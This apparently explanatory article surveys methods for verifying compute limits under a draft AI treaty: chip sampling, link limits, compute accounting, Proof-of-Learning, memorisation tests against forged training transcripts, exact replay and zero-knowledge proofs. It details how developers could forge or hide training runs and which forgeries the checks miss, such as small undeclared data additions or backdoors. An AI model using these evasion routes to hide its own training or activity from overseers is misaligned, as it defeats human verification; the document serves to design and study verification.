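The directory excludes consumer graphics cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090 exchanges data with other chips at 64 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100, but the paper cites research showing that large-scale training on such cards may be possible, though substantially slower and more expensive. If that became practical, Shavit suggests locating the buildings that house the cards or regulating the powerful network switches that connect them.

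### Training across many small sites

Decentralised training could undermine the assumption that a large run needs a large site. It splits the training of one model among many weakly connected groups of chips, each of which can take hundreds of steps on its own before the groups combine their weights. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 this way, using machines on three continents. The model has 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens, so by the rule of six FLOPs per weight per token, the run took 6 × 10²² FLOPs. That is negligible beside a limit of 10²⁷ FLOPs, but the draft treaty's limit is only about 17 times higher than the run's total.

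About 130 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOPs in 90 days at full speed, so nine clusters of 16 would be enough if they lost little time to slow connections. The draft forbids this by counting clusters that work together as one, but the Verifier would still have to notice that they were working together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already concluded that inspectors may need to monitor relatively small data centres, because sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could share a large run. They would also track chips rather than search for buildings. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of their work adds that watching only the large sites gives cheats a reason to move to smaller ones.

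### Better algorithms

Developers also need less compute each year for the same result. Google trained its PaLM language model in 2022 with 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. DeepSeek-R1, a far more capable model from 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and MIRI says more recent data suggest a much faster decline. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself.

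The sampling rule requires more inspections over time, both because the stock of chips grows and because the runs worth catching shrink. If computing power keeps tripling every year and the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two thirds, the number of inspections needed rises ninefold a year. Catching training runs for a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would require 1,500 inspections a year now and 1.1 million a year in three years.

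Shavit defends the scheme by arguing that the newest capabilities appear first in the largest runs, which stay easy to sample because they grow along with the stock of chips. The scheme could then give society some time to prepare before smaller developers catch up, but it couldn't keep a capability out of reach permanently. Scher and colleagues want to do that, so their draft also restricts research into decentralised methods and more efficient training. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, since ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. A commenter under MIRI's explanation thought that 10²⁰ FLOPs might already be enough for superintelligence. One H100 can do that much computation in little more than a day, and no inspection scheme could prevent a run that small.

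### Limiting links and accounting for chip time

Scher and Thiergart's most promising answer to decentralised training is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. Such a group can still be used to answer users' questions, because text takes up little space. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second at four bytes per token, the whole group sends out about one megabyte a second. Sharing a training step for a model of Chinchilla's size means moving about 140 gigabytes, which would take nearly four hours even at ten megabytes a second.

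Combining weights only once every 500 steps would cut the average delay to 28 seconds a step, and compression could reduce it further. The limit therefore has to be tight, which causes problems for services that produce video. It is also weak against reinforcement learning, because much of that work is generating answers, as in ordinary use. However, a link limit needs only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors can check it without seeing any code. They need access to the building to confirm that nobody has added a cable.

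Under compute accounting, the data centre records what its chips did, and the Verifier checks parts of the record by repeating the work on computers that both sides trust. The owner must then show that the chip time left unaccounted for is too short for a violation. A site with 10,000 H100s has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. A 10²⁴ FLOP run takes about 11,600 chip-days, so the owner must account for more than 96 per cent of the time to rule one out. To rule out a 10²⁵ FLOP run, 62 per cent is enough. The Verifier also has to check how long each job needs, or the owner could declare a slow version of a lawful job, run a faster one, and use the time saved for something else.

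Compute accounting works for a single site only if link limits stop the site from sharing its run with others. If a 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOPs were spread across 20 million H100s, it would take 0.64 per cent of their available time, and idle or broken chips could easily account for more than that.

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of their mechanisms needed years of research, but that inspectors with enough access could often make up for missing technology. By the same reasoning, the draft treaty allows inspectors to stay permanently at declared sites, much as the American nuclear regulator keeps two inspectors at every commercial power plant. If the inspectors still can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch the chips off.

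## Proving which training run produced the weights

A weight snapshot holds only the part of the model on one chip. It doesn't show how big the whole model is, what data it was trained on, or how long training had run.

The snapshot becomes useful when the Prover accounts for it with a training transcript, which contains the settings (including the code and the random seed), the training data in the order it was used, and the checkpoints saved along the way. Training is nearly deterministic, so rerunning it with the true settings and data reproduces the logged weights almost exactly. The scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* requires the Prover to have a transcript for every run on a sampled chip, including small runs, because the Verifier can't tell a small run's snapshot from a large run's.

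Repeating the whole run to check it would take as much computation as the original. The result also wouldn't match exactly, because chips round sums slightly differently depending on the order of addition. Even a match wouldn't prove how the weights were produced, because a Prover could claim that the logged weights were the random starting point of a run that had not yet begun, which would leave nothing to repeat.

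### Proof-of-Learning and spot checks

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues published Proof-of-Learning, a protocol for disputes over who owns a model. A thief has only the final weights, while the real developer also has the history. The Verifier checks that the starting weights look random, picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, and repeats only the training between them. Starting from checkpoint Wᵢ and using the declared data for k steps, the Verifier arrives at weights W′ᵢ₊ₖ and accepts the segment if

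‖W′ᵢ₊ₖ − Wᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε.

The left side is the distance between the retrained weights and the reported ones, and ε is a tolerance for rounding noise.

The Verifier can check a long run by retraining a small share of its segments. If 10 per cent of the segments are false, 22 random picks find at least one with probability 1 − 0.9²², or about 90 per cent. In a run with 1,000 segments, that means repeating 2.2 per cent of the training. If only 1 per cent of the segments are false, the Verifier needs about 230 picks. Short runs require retraining a larger share. With two false segments out of 18, the Verifier would have to retrain 12 for the same 90 per cent chance of finding one.

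Even 2.2 per cent of a frontier run's compute is a lot. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOPs, it would occupy about 2,800 H100s for 90 days at full speed. Saving ten times as many checkpoints would cut the compute needed to repeat each segment to a tenth, but 10,000 checkpoints of a model with 405 billion weights fill about 8 petabytes.

Spot checks also work only if a false segment fails when the Verifier retrains it. Researchers soon built false histories that passed the original Proof-of-Learning checks. Some of these histories exploited the tolerance ε, and others the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights or the data.

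### Why Shavit's problem is harder

Shavit calls the task of proving which training run produced the weights Proof-of-Training-Transcript. It is harder than settling an ownership dispute, where a thief doesn't know the true history and wouldn't spend more on a forgery than on training a new model. Shavit's Prover did the training, so it has the true transcript to work from, and a state might willingly pay twice the cost of a run to hide it. In Shavit's terms, a protocol is J-efficient if the Verifier's checks take at most J time, and F-hard if nobody can produce a passing forgery in less than F time. A forgery is a transcript that differs substantially from the true one in its data or settings.

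The definition rules out only fast forgeries that pass with a probability above 1 − δ₂, so if δ₂ is small, it still allows a forgery that passes half the time. The follow-up paper by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud fixes this by requiring the Verifier to reject every feasible forgery with high probability.

Shavit left the problem unsolved but suggested several ways to make forgery harder:

- The Prover has to commit to a transcript before learning which tests the Verifier will run, and the Verifier can keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.
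- Every run has to start from weights that a public random generator produces from a short seed. Otherwise the Prover could report one long run as many short ones, each "starting" where the last had ended.
- The chip's firmware can log a hash of the settings and data before training begins. At that point the Prover doesn't know what weights a later snapshot will catch, so it can't prepare a false transcript that leads to them.

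The Verifier holds only the part of the weights that was in one chip's memory. Shavit argues that inventing the rest would probably be no easier for the Prover than forging the whole model, since the invented layers would have to supply the logged layers with plausible inputs and corrections at every step.

### Checking secret records in a trusted cluster

To keep the developer's data and weights secret, Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, which has no connection to the outside and no permanent storage. A check would go like this:

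1. The Prover gives the Verifier hashes of the settings, data and checkpoints.
2. The Verifier chooses which segments to test and enters their hashes into the cluster.
3. The Prover loads the real files, and the cluster confirms that they match the hashes.
4. The cluster retrains the segments and compares the result with the checkpoints and with the chip's snapshot.
5. It outputs "passed" or "failed".

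The same cluster can then test the finished model or search a sample of its training data for forbidden material. Each type of AI chip might need its own cluster.

Both sides have to trust the machines, which is difficult between rival states. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests using at least three separate sets of machines, with one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party, and releasing a result only if all of them agree. The processor that repeats a computation never receives the claimed answer, so a compromised one can't copy it. Arms-control researchers have built simpler devices on the same principle, which analyse radiation from a warhead and show inspectors only a yes or no. According to the draft, the whole installation might fit in three server racks. That seems plausible for spot checks on a model's answers,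 but three racks can't hold the 2,800 H100s in the example above.

### A seed computed from the data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses a slightly narrower problem, Proof-of-Training-Data, which doesn't include checking the settings. Its protocol must ensure that the reported checkpoints come from real training on the reported data, and that the Prover can't find a second dataset that would lead to the same weights.

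For the latter, the Prover computes the random seed from the data itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r).

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the pieces of training data, and ∘ joins the hashes end to end. The 32-bit number r lets the Prover train on the same data more than once with different seeds. Public generators turn the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the data. The last pieces in that order serve as held-out data for later tests, so the Prover can't hand-pick those either.

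Changing one bit of the training data gives a new seed, and therefore unrelated starting weights and an unrelated data order. The Prover therefore has to fix the whole dataset before it knows any of the run's weights. This blocks the known forgeries that depend on choosing a convenient starting point or tailoring data to particular weights.

The argument that nobody can find, by searching, a random seed that leads to chosen final weights is informal. It relies on a symmetry: reordering the units in a network's hidden layer changes the weights but not the network's behaviour. A layer of 1,000 units has more than 10²⁵⁶⁷ orderings, so training from a new seed will almost certainly end at different weights. The argument fails for very simple models, where every seed leads to the same final weights, and Choi and colleagues leave open exactly which assumptions it needs.

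### The memorisation test

Retraining is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for something cheap enough to run on every segment. They found that language models briefly remember what they have just read. The loss L measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a piece of data d and weights W,

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − L(d, W).

M is the average held-out loss minus the loss on a data segment d, so losses of 3.20 and 3.15 give an M of 0.05. In honest training, M jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, then slowly fades. A chart of M with one row per data segment and one column per checkpoint therefore has a bright diagonal. A made-up checkpoint has no such peak for the data that supposedly produced it.

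The same effect shows whether the Prover used the order set by the seed. If the order is wrong, the jump in M for a sampled text is as likely to be above the median for the whole dataset as below it. In that case, 65 or more of 100 sampled texts would be above the median less than once in 500 tries.

To look for omitted data, the Verifier takes the 10 per cent of held-out texts whose M rose least and notes the range of their increases. Few texts that were actually used in training should fall in that range. If the Prover skipped half of the reported texts, about a tenth of the skipped ones would fall there, so the range would hold at least about 5 per cent of all reported texts. Dividing the share of reported texts in the range by 10 per cent gives an upper estimate of the share the Prover left out.

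### What the experiments caught

The main experiments used the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Choi and colleagues trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments. They also tested published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. Pythia's makers disclose the exact order of the training data.

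| False record | Memorisation tests | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Spliced: the record switches to a different run after the ninth checkpoint | Memory of earlier data stops abruptly at the join | The weights jump at the join |
| Interpolated: blends of two real checkpoints stand in for training | The usual diagonal is missing, even with 1% of the data | Held-out loss can look normal |
| Added: one segment includes undeclared data | No difference | The weights change unusually much; retraining gives a clear mismatch |
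| Omitted: the model skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data | The estimate separates even the 5% case from honest training | Retraining can confirm it |

Undeclared training data matters most to a regulator, since a developer with something to hide will leave it out of the transcript. The memorisation test can't find this data because the Verifier doesn't know which texts to try. Retraining did detect it, both at 50 per cent more web text and at 5 per cent more code. If the Prover adds data throughout the run, retraining a few random segments should be enough to expose it. If the Prover adds a lot to a few segments, the Verifier can identify them by the unusual change in weights. A modest amount added to a few segments would probably go undetected.

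The new tests use 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training. For each segment, the Verifier calculates losses on three samples of text, each 1 per cent of the segment's size. One comes from the segment itself, one from all the training data and one from the held-out data. The Verifier tests the segment's own sample at two checkpoints, so there are four calculations, each using about a third as much compute as training on the same text. The 1.3 per cent excludes retraining, which is the only reliable check for added data. Retraining two of the 18 GPT-2 segments would add 11 per cent.

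Chinchilla's training run used almost 90,000 times as much compute as the GPT-2 run, at an estimated six FLOPs per weight per token. There is some reason to expect the method to work on bigger models. The memorisation effect was clearer in the larger Pythia models. At the end of training, it was still visible in the one with a billion weights but had become faint in the smallest. The omission estimate failed only on the smallest model.

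### What the tests miss

Choi and colleagues claim that the protocol catches the forgeries they tried and the scalable ones already published, but not that it is secure. It can't detect small additions to the training data, so it won't settle a copyright dispute or find a backdoor that needs little data. It also misses slight edits to the weights. Combinations of forgeries might defeat checks that catch each one separately, and misreported settings might hide a suspicious change in the weights. Choi and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

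The experiments also gave the Verifier full access to the data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues suggest moving the checks to a trusted cluster, but they didn't build one. The Verifier also needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run, which may be impossible to get if the developer uses its own chips. To get round this, the Prover could retrain a suspicious segment itself and save checkpoints at closer intervals. The Verifier could then repeat the tests on those checkpoints until the remaining pieces were small enough to retrain.

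### Exact replay

Retraining would be a much stricter test without the tolerance ε. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the tolerance for small models. The trainer calculates at higher precision than the model needs and rounds after each layer. Two chips usually round to the same number, but sometimes their results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded when a result was close to a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way.

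This method gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia graphics card, both for an image model with 23 million weights and for further training of a GPT-2 with 117 million. The auditor can then compare hashes of the weights instead of measuring the distance between them. If the final hashes differ, a binary search through the earlier ones finds the step where the two runs first differed.

The prototype slowed the trainer by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 and the auditor by 1.3 to 1.7. Storage is the bigger problem. The auditor used fewer than one in a million of the logged choices, but the log for GPT-2 took 18 megabytes for each step of only 512 tokens. At that rate, the log for the 8.8 billion tokens in the Choi experiment would fill roughly 300 terabytes. Srivastava and colleagues also left training across many chips to future work.

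If the Verifier can use the same type of chip, the developer can instead make the software add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang reported in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that this slows the training of a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. Developers often split single layers of very large models across chips, and in that case the existing settings for repeatable results reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64 to 89 per cent.

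Research on verifying inference (running a finished model) is further along. Cankaya reproduced a model's calculations bit for bit in software that imitates several Nvidia chips, without needing those chips (*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, 2026). The developer has to record details such as how many requests the chip processed together, but doesn't have to slow the model down.

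In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) accept small differences and measure them instead. A language model picks each token partly at random, but a Verifier that knows the random seed can work out which token the model should have picked. Over 98 per cent of tokens matched the Verifier's exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly substituted a cheaper, more coarsely rounded version of the model.

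Neither method checks training, but both would help Shavit's scheme indirectly by testing a Prover's claim that its chips were busy answering users. A commenter under *A system overview* argued that training is harder to verify because each step depends on the one before, so there is no way to check a sample with little computation. Saved checkpoints do make this possible, as Proof-of-Learning showed, but only if the software on thousands of chips produces repeatable results. In the same discussion, Cankaya pointed to a June 2026 note on verification algorithms by Amodo Design as recent work on both problems.

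### Reinforcement learning

Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own scored answers. This data doesn't exist until the model produces it, so the Prover can't hash it beforehand to fix the seed. Their defence against a second, false dataset depends on that seed, and without it the Prover regains some freedom to tailor the data.

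This gap has become more serious since 2023. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as "increasingly load-bearing" for the abilities of frontier models, although they say pre-training, the initial stage of learning from a fixed dataset, is still the largest single block of training compute. One of the rules Shavit hoped to verify was a limit on reinforcement learning.

Replaying inference exactly might fill part of the gap. If the Verifier can regenerate the model's answers from a checkpoint and a random seed, the Prover can't invent them. The Verifier would also have to check the scores, which may come from another model or from running code. Neither Cankaya nor Karvonen and colleagues tried this on a training run.

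### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of cryptography that convinces the Verifier that a calculation was correct without revealing the data in it. It could make the trusted cluster unnecessary. Shavit dismissed the technique in 2023 as too slow for training, and the measured costs are still very high:

- **Inference:** one pass through a 13-billion-weight model takes 803 seconds to prove on a single A100.
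- **Fine-tuning:** one step on a model of the same size takes about 250 seconds, when the training adjusts only a small set of added weights.
- **Full training:** Srivastava and colleagues cite 22 minutes for one step on 16 images, with a network of about 10 million weights.

Proving only a sample of answers makes the amount of computation manageable for inference. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calculates that 100 chips could prove about 11,000 answers a day from a fleet of 200,000 chips running a model of that size. If every proof succeeded, the Verifier could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.03 per cent of the answers broke the rules. However, the existing systems prove a whole-number version of the calculation, which differs slightly from the one the chip performed.

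Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to extend sampling to training. The developer commits to the data, starting weights and network design in advance, and publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. Network taps record hashes of the traffic between servers to prevent the developer from committing to a run that never happened. The Verifier then picks steps at random, and the developer proves that selected calculations within them were correct, using the chip's real arithmetic.

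They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, not counting the proofs themselves. Nobody has measured it at that scale. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each token, as many frontier models do. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept in about three years, which would be mid-2029.
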